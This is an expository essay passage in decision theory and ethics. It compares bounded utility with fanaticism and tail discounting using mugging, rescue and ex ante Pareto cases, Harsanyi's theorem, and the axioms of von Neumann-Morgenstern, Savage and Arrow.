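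Agents who follow rival theories therefore have to refuse a step too, and they may refuse much earlier. Tail discounting, for example, ignores the best and worst outcomes up to some small total probability, except to break ties. Suppose an agent ignores the best one-millionth of outcomes, and a raffle gives slightly more than a one in a million chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change raises the prize to 10,000 lives but lowers its probability to slightly less than one in a million, and saves 999 lives in the remaining cases where the raffle would have saved 1,000. The agent ignores the 10,000 lives, compares the 999 with the previous 1,000, and concludes that the change makes things worse. The hyperbolic agent in the original raffle accepts every change up to 10²² lives.

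So the raffle is an objection to every moderate theory and gives no reason to prefer one of them to bounded utility. A bounded agent makes odd refusals when the quantities are enormous, whatever the probabilities, whereas a tail discounter makes them near one particular probability, even when the quantities are familiar.

### Where to draw the line

A defender of any moderate theory has to explain why one step in the series is acceptable and the next, which looks just like it, is not. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) answers that this is the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. If the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is similarly vague, we should expect that no particular step will look like the place to stop, and that the first prospect will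 look clearly better than the last, as it does.

Barrett defends theories that ignore negligible probabilities, and his reply does not carry over to bounded utility unchanged. He weakens the principle that a large enough gain always makes up for a slight drop in probability, so that it applies only when both probabilities are non-negligible. A bounded agent violates even this weaker principle. For example, the person in the table turns down 100,000 years at a probability of 0.995, which is not negligible.

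A defender of bounded utility can still apply the idea of vagueness to the quantity of the good. There may be no exact number of years at which a life becomes too long to be worth risking for a longer one. If k could reasonably be anything from 100 to 10,000 years, a person with the exponential curve might stop at 1,000 years, at 100,000, or somewhere between. This explains why the stopping point seems arbitrary, but to explain why there should be one when the risk is only 0.1%, the defender still needs a reason to think that extra years eventually matter less.

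### Gains that are likely

Barrett also argues that bounded utility fails to capture the intuition against fanaticism because it gives the wrong answer even when success is likely. In his case "Likely Utopia", a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research is intuitively better. But if the world already contains enough value, saving 1,000 lives could bring utility so close to its bound that, on the bounded view, the donor should save them instead of funding the research.

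Near the bound, the charity adds very little utility too, so closeness to the bound is not enough to produce this result. The donor prefers the charity only if the 1,000 lives cover more than 90% of the remaining distance to the bound. On the exponential curve, this requires k to be below about 434 lives, however many people already exist. On the hyperbolic curve, it requires k and the existing population to add up to fewer than about 111 lives. A donor with k = 10¹⁰ therefore funds the research on either curve, provided the size of the existing population is known. The objection works against a very low bound, or against a curve that levels off abruptly, like the cut-off line.

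Barrett's second case makes the population uncertain. You almost certainly live in a world of 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are the only person who exists. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the other people exist, and the other adds a single life if you are alone. If the utility of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the upper bound, a bounded agent chooses the option that adds a single life, which Barrett calls "worse than fanatical".

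This has the same structure as the case of the Utopians and their falsified history, and how serious it is again depends on the curve. An agent with the exponential curve makes the bad choice only if k is below about 165 million lives. An agent with the hyperbolic curve never makes it with these numbers, whatever its k. But if the known population were much larger, an exponential agent with a much larger k would make the bad choice too. Barrett doesn't regard the matter as settled, and allows that some people may in the end find bounded utility the best of the moderate theories.

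### How far to trust intuitions about such cases

All these tests rely on intuitions about numbers outside anyone's experience. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* collects evidence that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson uses this evidence to cast doubt on the intuition against fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas add that people find it hard to comprehend payoffs that grow without limit.

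The same doubts apply to the tests of a ceiling. Someone who can't distinguish a 1% risk from no risk may also be too quick to dismiss the devil's 0.1%, and people can't judge well how much better 10⁸⁰ years would be than 10¹⁰ years if they can't grasp the larger number. Barrett accepts that first reactions may mislead, but thinks the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger on reflection, partly because fanaticism has its own theoretical problems, including conflicts with dominance principles.

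Giving less weight to intuitions about very large numbers helps bounded utility more than it helps fanaticism. An agent whose utility has a reasonably high bound agrees with common sense when comparing ten years with a hundred, or a thousand lives with a million, and disagrees only where intuition is least reliable. To accept fanaticism, we have to set aside an intuition in cases where the sacrifice is ordinary, such as a life that a donor could certainly save, and only the promised reward is too large to comprehend. But the raffle also relies on a general principle, that a tenfold gain in a likely outcome outweighs one life in an unlikely one, and someone who accepts that principle for reasons unrelated to size can't dismiss the raffle so easily.

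### Small changes in probability

A mugger offers a tiny chance of something that would otherwise not happen. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney points out that most real decisions with small probabilities involve outcomes that could easily happen anyway. A voter's preferred candidate usually has a fair chance of winning, and one vote raises that chance very slightly. Staying at home to watch television improves every possible outcome a little, because the voter gets an hour of television whoever wins, while voting moves a small amount of probability from a bad outcome to a good one.

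Anyone who rejects fanaticism because it gives too much weight to tiny probabilities should presumably also reject it here. Tarsney therefore distinguishes two versions of anti-fanaticism. On the narrow version, some sure good is preferable to a small enough chance of anything better. On the general version, there is some improvement and some small probability p such that the agent would rather make the improvement in every outcome than shift a probability of p or less from any outcome to any better one. The same p must apply however likely the better outcome already is.

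In Tarsney's series of trades, an agent starts with n + 1 improvements for certain and ends up with n. The trades show that the general version of anti-fanaticism conflicts with three principles taken together: preferences never run in a circle, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and any outcome can be made better or worse. An agent with a bounded utility function that never reaches its ceiling or floor satisfies all three, so it can't be anti-fanatical in the general sense, though it is in the narrow one.

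The size of this failure depends on how likely the good outcome already is. Suppose an agent has the exponential curve with k = 10¹⁰. Humanity will either flourish, which brings utility almost to its upper bound, or suffer a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive. The agent can either save one life, whichever outcome occurs, or slightly lower the chance of catastrophe. The table gives the reduction at which the agent is indifferent between the two options.

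| Chance of catastrophe | Reduction worth one sure life |
|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1% | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The top row is close to an ordinary mugging, and the agent's threshold there is 1/k. In the lower rows, the threshold falls in proportion to the risk, because the saved life adds noticeable utility only if the catastrophe happens. The agent will give up one life to remove a ten-billionth of the remaining risk, however small that risk is. General anti-fanaticism requires a single p that works for every row, and no such p exists.

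In every row, an agent with no ceiling who expects a future of 10¹⁴ lives would give up a life to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁴. The bounded agent demands a larger reduction whenever that chance is above 1 in 10,000, and one 5,000 times as large when the chance is even. A ceiling therefore still does much of what its defenders want when the outcome is seriously in doubt, but not when things will almost certainly go well.

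Tail discounting does worse than bounded utility in some of these cases. Barrett imagines a charity that would certainly save 1,000 lives and a research project with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷. He then adds a 1% chance that the 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway. A tail discounter doesn't ignore a 1% chance, so it now counts the tiny amount the research adds to that chance, and funds the research. An agent with bounded utility and k = 10¹⁰ still chooses the charity, which adds about 10⁻⁷ to its expected utility, while the research adds 10⁻¹⁸. Barrett's preferred theory, which ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference, also favours the charity, but it has the drawbacks of measuring everything against what would have happened anyway.

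Tarsney describes a theory that fully satisfies general anti-fanaticism. An agent following it orders each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options percentile by percentile. The agent prefers an option that is better over a large enough share of the percentiles and worse over only a tiny share, however much is at stake in the tiny share. The agent's preferences are circular, but if it ignores only differences in probability smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, each cycle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody is likely to exploit it. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a serious drawback.

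He recommends giving up complete preferences instead. An agent might start with no preference between a sure improvement and a small shift in probability, choose the improvement, and treat that choice as binding. In the series of trades, it could accept every trade but the last, which it would refuse because its earlier choices commit it to preferring what it has. It would act like an anti-fanatic for a very long time without trading its way to a certain loss, although it would very probably end with fewer improvements than it started with. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a more general form of this middle position, arguing that rational people may differ widely in how they treat extreme risks and that only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are irrational.

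## Testing the bound against what is better for each person

According to the ex ante Pareto principle, one prospect is better overall than another if, before anyone knows how things will turn out, it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Utilitarians often use this principle against rivals such as prioritarianism. Kosonen shows that an agent violates it if it ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and maximises the expected value of a bounded function of that total. Such an agent sometimes chooses a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

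### A gamble that is better for everyone

In this example, the world has 10 billion people, who will all get the same outcome. An ordinary good life counts as 1 unit of welfare, and one prospect is better for a person than another whenever it gives that person more welfare on average. The agent applies the hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰ to total welfare and chooses between two prospects that depend on a fair coin.

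| Prospect | Each person's welfare on heads | On tails | Average for each person | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Risky | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.474 |

Risky is better for all 10 billion people, but the agent chooses Safe. It would still choose Safe if heads gave each person 1.99 units, which would make Risky almost 25% better than Safe on average.

Kosonen's own example has only one person, Alice. Safe gives her a welfare of 1, and Risky gives her an even chance of 1 + δ + ε or 1 − δ. The small bonus ε makes Risky better for her. But wherever the social curve f bends downwards, some values of δ and ε satisfy

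f(1) − f(1 − δ) > f(1 + δ + ε) − f(1)

This means that the possible loss lowers social utility by more than the possible gain raises it, so the agent chooses Safe.

With one person and k = 10¹⁰, the conflict is tiny. If δ is half a life, the agent goes against what is better for Alice only when the bonus is worth less than a tenth of a second of good life, because the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. The conflict is large in the table because the gamble there covers a large part of the curve.

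### When each person is cautious too

A defender might reply that people should be cautious about their own welfare. If Alice's utility bends in the same way as the social curve, she will agree with the agent whenever she is the only person in the world. Kosonen answers by adding other people whose fortunes depend on the same coin. Here is a version with numbers:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
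| 100 billion other people, whatever the agent does | Good lives | Neutral lives, which add nothing to the total |
| Alice, if the agent chooses Risky | 100 happy years | 49 happy years |
| Alice, if the agent chooses Safe | 50 happy years | 50 happy years |

Suppose Alice's utility for happy years follows a hyperbolic curve with a scale of 1,000 years. The 50 years she might gain are still worth about 48 times as much to her as the year she might lose. Risky is therefore much better for her, and it makes no difference to anyone else. But with k = 10¹⁰, the social curve is 121 times flatter on heads than on tails, so the agent chooses Safe. That choice gives Alice 24.5 fewer happy years on average and benefits nobody. If the social curve is exponential, it is about 22,000 times flatter on heads than on tails.

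Kosonen also gives a general argument that makes no assumption about Alice's attitude to risk. Suppose a gamble gives her an even chance of gaining or losing δ, and the agent never ranks it below leaving things alone, however much welfare other people have. Then raising total welfare from δ to 2δ must add at least as much utility as raising it from 0 to δ, and each further increase of δ must add at least as much utility as the one before. After n increases, utility has risen by at least n times what the first one added, so it is unbounded above. Similarly, if the agent never ranks leaving things alone below the gamble, utility is unbounded below.

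An agent with both bounds must therefore prefer the gamble at some totals and prefer leaving things alone at others. But whether the gamble is better for Alice doesn't depend on other people's welfare, so at some total the agent prefers the option that is worse for her. If the two options are equally good for her, the agent violates the companion principle that prospects equally good for everyone are equally good overall. An exponential curve with no lower bound can avoid this argument, because the agent and Alice might both refuse the gamble at every total, but it is still vulnerable to the case with 100 billion other people.

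### Harsanyi's theorem

These conflicts follow from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the theorem the seminal work on combining people's preferences under risk, and cites a long debate about its ethical meaning and its treatment of equity.

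Two people are enough to show why. Write U(a, b) for social utility when Alice's utility is a and Bob's is b, and let U(0, 0) = 0. In one gamble, heads gives Alice a and Bob b, and tails gives them both 0. In another, heads gives Alice a and Bob 0, and tails gives Alice 0 and Bob b. Alice has an even chance of a or 0 in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The gambles are equally good for each of them, and so by the companion principle they are equally good overall:

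½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b)

So U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b), and social utility is a sum with one part for each person. When a gamble affects only Alice, the social ranking of the options must match the ranking by what is better for her, so her part is a fixed multiple of her own utility.

This rules out any further curvature at the social level. Suppose we replace Alice and Bob with two groups of 10 billion people, and each person has either a good life or a neutral one. If both groups always get the same outcome, with an even chance of good lives, the hyperbolic agent's expected utility is ½ × 0.667 = 0.333. If exactly one group gets good lives, and each group is equally likely to be the one, it is 0.5. The agent strongly prefers the second arrangement, although everyone has the same 50% chance of a good life in both.

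Harsanyi's theorem allows a ceiling on each person's utility. If nobody's utility can exceed M, the sum for N people can't exceed N × M. But this limit rises with N, so the orphan mugger can still defeat an agent that bounds only each person's welfare.

A defender could point out that the conflict is small where the curve is almost straight. Nascimento (2025) makes this precise in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*. If a group's utility function comes close to satisfying the Pareto conditions, it differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half the violation allowed. But a ceiling stops the mugger only if the curve bends far from a straight line at the totals he promises.

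Giving up the continuity axiom, one of Harsanyi's assumptions about expected utility, does not help either. According to Kosonen, this axiom requires utility to be bounded, so the original theorem can't support total utilitarianism with unbounded utility. But *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives a similar result without continuity. For a finite population, the social ranking still follows expected total utility.

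### Fanaticism about rescues

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* uses a principle related to ex ante Pareto, but weaker, to argue for fanaticism in rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, where there is one person. It can reach the large island, where there are four people, only if the sea is calm, which has probability 1/3.

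Now suppose that nobody knows who is on which island, and that every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. If the captain heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If he heads for the large one, each has a chance of 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15. The large island is better for all five. Kowalczyk extends this verdict to the original case, where everyone's location is known, by using four premises:

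- The greater-chance principle: in a rescue, it is better if every affected person has a greater chance of being saved.
- Impartiality: saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of other people.
- Statewise indifference: two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.
- Transitivity.

The first premise implies that the large island is the better choice when nobody knows who is where. In each state of the sea, each option saves as many people as its counterpart in the original case, so the second and third premises imply that the two are equally good. By transitivity, the large island is also better in the original case.

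Suppose there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and a rescue boat has a probability p of reaching the large island. Each person's chance of rescue is n/(n + m) if the boat goes to the small island and p × m/(n + m) if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is better for each person whenever p × m is more than n, however small p is.

An agent that maximises a bounded function of the number saved accepts the last three premises, so it must reject the greater-chance principle. Suppose p is 10⁻¹⁶, k is 10¹⁰, and there is one person on the small island and 10¹⁷ on the large one. The agent heads for the small island, even if nobody knows who is where and going to the large one would make each person ten times as likely to survive. Capping each person's welfare doesn't help, because each person either lives or dies, and nobody is trading a smaller benefit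 for a larger one.

The alternative is to reject impartiality and give people unequal weights with a finite sum. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, point out that such a theory satisfies ex ante Pareto and has a ceiling if each person's utility is bounded, but they call it wildly unfair.

A defender of bounds can also question what "every affected person" means. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify that person. In the case of the unknown locations, the person named Ann has a better chance if the captain heads for the large island. But the person on the small island, whoever that is, will certainly survive if the captain heads there and will die if he doesn't. If we identify people by their location, heading for the large island is no longer better for everyone.

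*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that rival descriptions like these arise in almost all policy choices, so the greater-chance principle needs a rule about which descriptions count. The objection seems weaker in another version of Kowalczyk's case, where the people are shipwreck survivors and unpredictable currents have not yet carried them to either island. It also doesn't help defend the bounded agent in Kosonen's examples, where the gamble affects only Alice or affects everyone in the same way.

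Kowalczyk suggests that our reluctance to accept fanatical conclusions comes partly from the difficulty of estimating small probabilities. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, with a margin of error of 1 in 100 quadrillion. The expected number of lives saved could be from 0.25 to 2.25, so we can reasonably doubt that the donation is better than saving one life for sure. But this difficulty explains only some of the reluctance. If the donation could save 100 times as many lives, the expected number would be between 25 and 225, and many people would still prefer to save one life for sure.

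### Unbounded theories break the principle too

Unbounded total utilitarianism also conflicts with principles of this kind. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, considers two people, Ann and Bob, who each have a ½ chance of welfare 2, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. In the first prospect, they always receive the same amount. In the second, one receives 2 and the other receives more, and each is equally likely to be the one who receives more.

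| Probability | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if they share the same luck | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Total if only one is lucky | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 16 = 18 |

Ann's chances are the same in both prospects, and so are Bob's. If prospects that give each person the same chances are equally good overall, these two are equally good. But the second gives a larger total at every probability, so by stochastic dominance anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare should rank it higher. Goodsell notes that a limit on how good a life can be would remove this conflict. He also proves a version in which every added life is equally good and only the number of people varies, and a limit on individual welfare doesn't remove the conflict in that version.

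In Hong and Russell's case "Two Teams", each person's welfare is also bounded. Infinitely many people are split between a red team and a blue team, and each team has a first group of 2 people, a second of 16, a third of 512, and so on. In both games, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. In the first game, a separate coin toss determines which team can win, and if heads first comes on toss n, everyone in that team's nth group gets a cake. In the second game, nobody gets anything if heads comes on the first toss. If it first comes on toss n + 1, everyone in the nth group of each team gets a cake.

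| Toss on which heads first comes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes in the first game | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cakes in the second game | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Each person has the same chance of a cake in both games, but the first game always produces more cakes. An agent that prefers more cakes must therefore violate ex ante Pareto or deny that a prospect is better if it is certain to turn out better. A ceiling on total utility makes no difference, because the agent still prefers more cakes to fewer.

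Kowalczyk's premises lead to a similar contradiction when infinitely many people might need rescue. He replies that our idea of "better" doesn't determine which premise to restrict in such cases, and that fanaticism about finite rescues is true whichever premise we restrict.

Ignoring small probabilities can conflict with what is better for each person even when far fewer people are involved. In Kosonen's example, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so firing is better for each of them. But the bullet will probably hit somebody, so firing is worse overall. Tail discounting doesn't help, because the excitement leaves no tie for the tiny probabilities to break.

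### Which principle to give up

Kosonen thinks her result undermines bounded utility as an alternative to fanaticism. She doesn't think it favours ignoring small probabilities, since that violates ex ante Pareto too. She also considers replacing total utilitarianism with the average view. If each person's welfare is bounded, so is the average, and for a fixed population the average is the total divided by a constant, which Harsanyi's theorem allows. But on the average view, adding people who suffer can be better than adding people with good lives.

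The average view also gives less protection than it seems to. In Kowalczyk's rescue, everyone already exists, so the averagist heads for the large island whenever the expected number of people saved is higher there. The averagist can refuse the orphan mugger only because the orphans may not exist. If trillions of orphans certainly existed and only the mugger's honesty were in doubt, the averagist would pay under the same conditions as a total utilitarian.

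A defender of a bounded function of total welfare has to limit ex ante Pareto instead. The agent still satisfies the principle when there is no risk, because the function always increases with total welfare. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a post on LessWrong, sets out a possible defence, which is that moral theory ranks sure outcomes and how to choose under risk is a separate question, so the Pareto principle may apply only to sure outcomes. The post adds that a bounded function of total welfare is rational but undermines the main arguments for utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's. Other arguments for adding up welfare use only sure outcomes, but they don't explain why an agent should refuse Alice a gamble that is better for her and affects nobody else.

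This is a serious problem for someone who became a total utilitarian because of Harsanyi's theorem. It matters less to someone who already cares more about how lives turn out than about the chances people had beforehand, as many egalitarians do. Fanatics have an advantage here, because they can satisfy ex ante Pareto whenever the numbers of possible people and outcomes are finite, while an agent with bounded utility can violate it in a choice that involves a single coin toss. But if Kowalczyk's other three premises are true, everyone who thinks the captain should save the one person on the small island has to reject the greater-chance principle, whether or not they put a bound on utility.

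## Arguments from the axioms of expected utility

An agent with bounded utility makes some odd choices about vast numbers and sometimes goes against what is better for everyone. Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent must have bounded utility, because the bound follows from the axioms that justify maximising expected utility. If they are right, fanatics can't appeal to expected utility theory, since its axioms exclude the unbounded utilities that fanaticism depends on.

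### What a representation theorem does

The calculations so far started with a utility function and worked out what the agent would choose. According to Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the orthodox view in decision theory goes the other way. It starts with an agent's preferences between uncertain options and shows that, if they satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities whose expected values rank the options in the same order. A result of this kind is a representation theorem. (Easwaran defends an alternative to the orthodox view.)

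On the orthodox view, a ceiling on utility is a fact about the agent's preferences. To say that saving 1,000 lives has 1,000 times the utility of saving one just means that the agent is indifferent between saving one person for sure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000. Utility has no ceiling if, for every n, there is some outcome such that the agent would prefer a 1 in n chance of it to saving one life for sure. Whether the axioms allow unbounded utility is therefore a question about which gambles a rational agent may accept.

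The best-known theorem is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s. In Kosonen's statement it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, is better than the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
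- Continuity: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

The gambles in the last axiom must give both X and Z some chance.

These axioms allow unbounded utility as long as every prospect has only finitely many possible outcomes. Take an agent that values n happy days n times as much as one. Every prospect then has a finite expected utility, and ranking prospects by expected utility satisfies the first three axioms and continuity. In the mugger's case, continuity requires that a small enough chance of what he promises be worse than keeping the wallet. If the wallet is worth one happy day, a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of 10¹⁸ days is worse than the wallet, and so is a 10⁻¹⁰¹ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ days.

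Continuity requires only that, for each prize, some probability of winning it is small enough to refuse. A fanatic can accept this, because that probability may shrink as the prize grows. A refusal threshold is a single probability small enough to refuse for every prize, and the four axioms don't imply that one exists when outcomes are finite in number.

### The proof from continuity

The situation changes if the theory also ranks prospects with infinitely many outcomes, because a single prospect can then contain an endless series of increasingly large prizes. Kosonen adapts the following proof from the economist David Kreps.

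Suppose utility has no ceiling. Then there are outcomes A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each at least twice as good as the one before. For simplicity, let utility be the number of lives saved, and let Aₙ be saving 2ⁿ lives. Let A be the St Petersburg gamble that gives A₁ with probability ½, A₂ with probability ¼, A₃ with probability ⅛, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, because each outcome adds one life to the sum. Let B be saving one life for sure, and C saving nobody. A is better than B, and B is better than C, so by continuity there must be some positive probability q such that getting A with probability q, and C otherwise, is worse than B. But however small q is, this mixture of A and C still has infinite expected utility, so it is better than B. This contradicts continuity, so utility must have a ceiling.

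A longer version of the proof avoids treating infinity as an expected utility, which someone might object to. Suppose the game stops after n tosses and saves nobody if heads has not come up by then. This shortened game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of n lives. A chance q of playing it is worth q × n lives, which is more than one life once n is above 1/q. If q is 10⁻¹⁶, a little over 10¹⁶ tosses are enough. The full game never saves fewer people than the shortened one and sometimes saves more, so the same chance of playing the full game is better still.

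This version needs the extra premise that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is never worse and may be better. Some premise like this is necessary because the four axioms alone don't connect the value of an infinite prospect with the values of its outcomes.

The same reasoning, applied to outcomes that get twice as bad at each step, shows that utility must also have a lower bound. Kosonen also points out that continuity rules out any outcome that is infinitely better than another good one, since any chance of it, however small, would be better than the lesser good for certain. Pascal's original wager therefore also violates continuity, because it treats heaven as an infinite reward.

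The game poses no problem for an agent with a bounded utility function. On the hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰, playing it is worth about as much as saving 33 lives for sure, so the agent would rather save one life for sure than have a less than roughly 3% chance of playing.

### Savage's axioms and Arrow's

In a 1954 book, Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken them as given. Savage's agent ranks acts, and any assignment of outcomes to states of the world counts as an act. The first six of his seven axioms imply that the agent maximises expected utility among acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The seventh extends this to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under one half of the seventh axiom, if the agent prefers an act f to every outcome that another act g could have, then f is at least as good as g.

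Savage thought his axioms allowed unbounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, reports that Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered, while working together on a related theory, that the axioms rule it out. The second edition of Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) has a footnote about the discovery.

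The proof again uses the St Petersburg gamble. Let f be the gamble A from the last proof, and let g be the same gamble, except that it saves 3 lives instead of 2 if the first toss is heads. Then g is better than f. But if utility is the number of lives saved, f is better than saving any particular number of lives for sure, by the argument from the shortened game. So f is better than every possible outcome of g, and by the seventh axiom f is at least as good as g. This contradicts g being better than f, and a similar contradiction arises for any unbounded utility function.

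Kenneth Arrow found the same consequence in a similar system. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, explains Arrow's version of continuity, which concerns sequences of events that become ever rarer and have no state in common, such as a coin landing tails on each of the first n tosses as n grows. If an agent prefers one action to another, then changing an action's consequences on a late enough event in such a sequence should not alter the preference.

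Arrow used boundedness to avoid the St Petersburg paradox, and economists have used his result to criticise the utility functions in their own models. *A Note on the Representation of Bounded Utility Functions* (2009) cites Arrow in objecting to power functions of wealth, which include Cramer's square root and have Bernoulli's logarithm as a limiting case. None of these functions is bounded both above and below. The square root and the logarithm have no upper bound, while more sharply curved functions in the family, such as −1/w for wealth w, have an upper bound but fall without limit as wealth approaches zero.

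Chichilnisky proves that, when utilities are bounded, Arrow's axiom is equivalent to insensitivity to rare events. For any two prospects that the agent ranks, there is some probability so small that changing their outcomes in any way on a less likely event never reverses the ranking. Anyone who wants a refusal threshold will welcome this property. Chichilnisky considers it a defect, because people respond strongly to rare catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and market crashes, and she does not think this makes them irrational. She would allow, for example, a rule that maximises expected utility while minimising the worst losses in a catastrophe. But a mugger can exploit an agent who worries about the worst case without considering how unlikely it is.

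### Countable independence

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reject the argument from continuity, but they reach a similar conclusion by strengthening independence instead. Ordinary independence covers mixtures of finitely many prospects. Their axiom, countable independence, covers infinite mixtures too:

*Suppose X₁ is no better than Y₁, X₂ is no better than Y₂, and so on. Then mixing all the Xs with some probabilities gives a prospect no better than mixing all the Ys with the same probabilities. If some Y with a positive probability is strictly better than its X, the mixture of Ys is strictly better.*

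Countable independence rules out any prospect that is better than every outcome it could have. Suppose X were such a prospect, with possible outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on. X is a mixture of these outcomes, and it is also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of infinitely many copies of itself. Since X is better than each xₙ, countable independence implies that the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of outcomes. But both mixtures are X, so X would be better than itself.

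An agent that values lives without limit ranks the St Petersburg gamble above each of its outcomes, which violates countable independence. More generally, the axiom rules out any infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. Conversely, Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence if they satisfy ordinary independence and contain no such series.

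They also show that infinite, hyperreal or surreal utilities don't solve the problem for an agent with unbounded utility. Suppose someone who values money without limit wants a fair price for a St Petersburg ticket. No finite sum is high enough, but anything worth more than every finite sum is too high, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. The ticket's value would have to lie above all the finite values but below anything greater than all of them, and no outcome could have such a value. The same argument applies to all three kinds of utility.

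Countable independence allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park, and prefers the park to staying home. She ranks prospects first by the chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy countable independence, but they violate continuity, and no assignment of real numbers represents them.

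Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that for any preferences the axiom permits, each outcome can be given a sequence of utilities, all between fixed bounds. The agent compares prospects by the expected value of the first entry, then by the second if the first is a tie, and so on. The sequence has a most important entry but need not have a least important one. An agent may therefore care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on without end. It may not care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the previous day's without end, because then no day would matter most.

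Countable independence alone is a weak defence against muggers. Maggie, who considers the aquarium infinitely better than the park, would give up a certain trip to the park for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the aquarium. An ordinary bounded utility function also requires continuity, which rules out infinitely better outcomes and so leaves a single level of utility.

### Axiom systems that allow unbounded utility

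The simplest way to keep unbounded utility is to exclude the prospects that cause trouble. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms that hold exactly when every prospect the theory admits has a finite expected utility and the agent ranks prospects by it. The axioms allow some prospects with infinitely many outcomes without requiring utility to be bounded.

Wakker does the same for Savage's system. He thinks the main fault in Savage's axioms is that they require the agent to rank all possible acts. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible complete ranking of them. His theorem relaxes this requirement, keeps Savage's other axioms, and adds a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, if an agent prefers act A to act B, it still prefers A after A's best outcomes are capped, provided the cap is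 high enough. The agent can then have unbounded utility and still evaluate familiar prospects such as a normal distribution of payoffs.

*Utility need not be bounded*, a post on LessWrong, also revises Savage's axioms. It attributes the bound to a defect in how most axiom systems handle infinite games. The revised system admits the St Petersburg gamble, but only as one of its "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians allow functions whose integral is infinite.

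These systems show that a fanatic can be consistent about a large class of prospects, but an agent can't always choose which prospects it faces. Under the version of Occam's razor that worried Yudkowsky, the size of a possible reward grows far faster than its probability shrinks. An agent who applies this rule to the consequences of everything it does may have no option with a finite expected utility, and a theory restricted to finite expectations then gives it no guidance.

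In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), Zachary Goodsell treats the puzzles about unbounded utility as a reason to re-examine the basic principles that connect probability with value, and aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. In *Symmetries of Value* (2025), Goodsell studies principles that can apply even when expected utility is undefined. According to these principles, the ranking of prospects should stay the same if every outcome's value shifts by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive factor, and it should reverse if every value changes sign.

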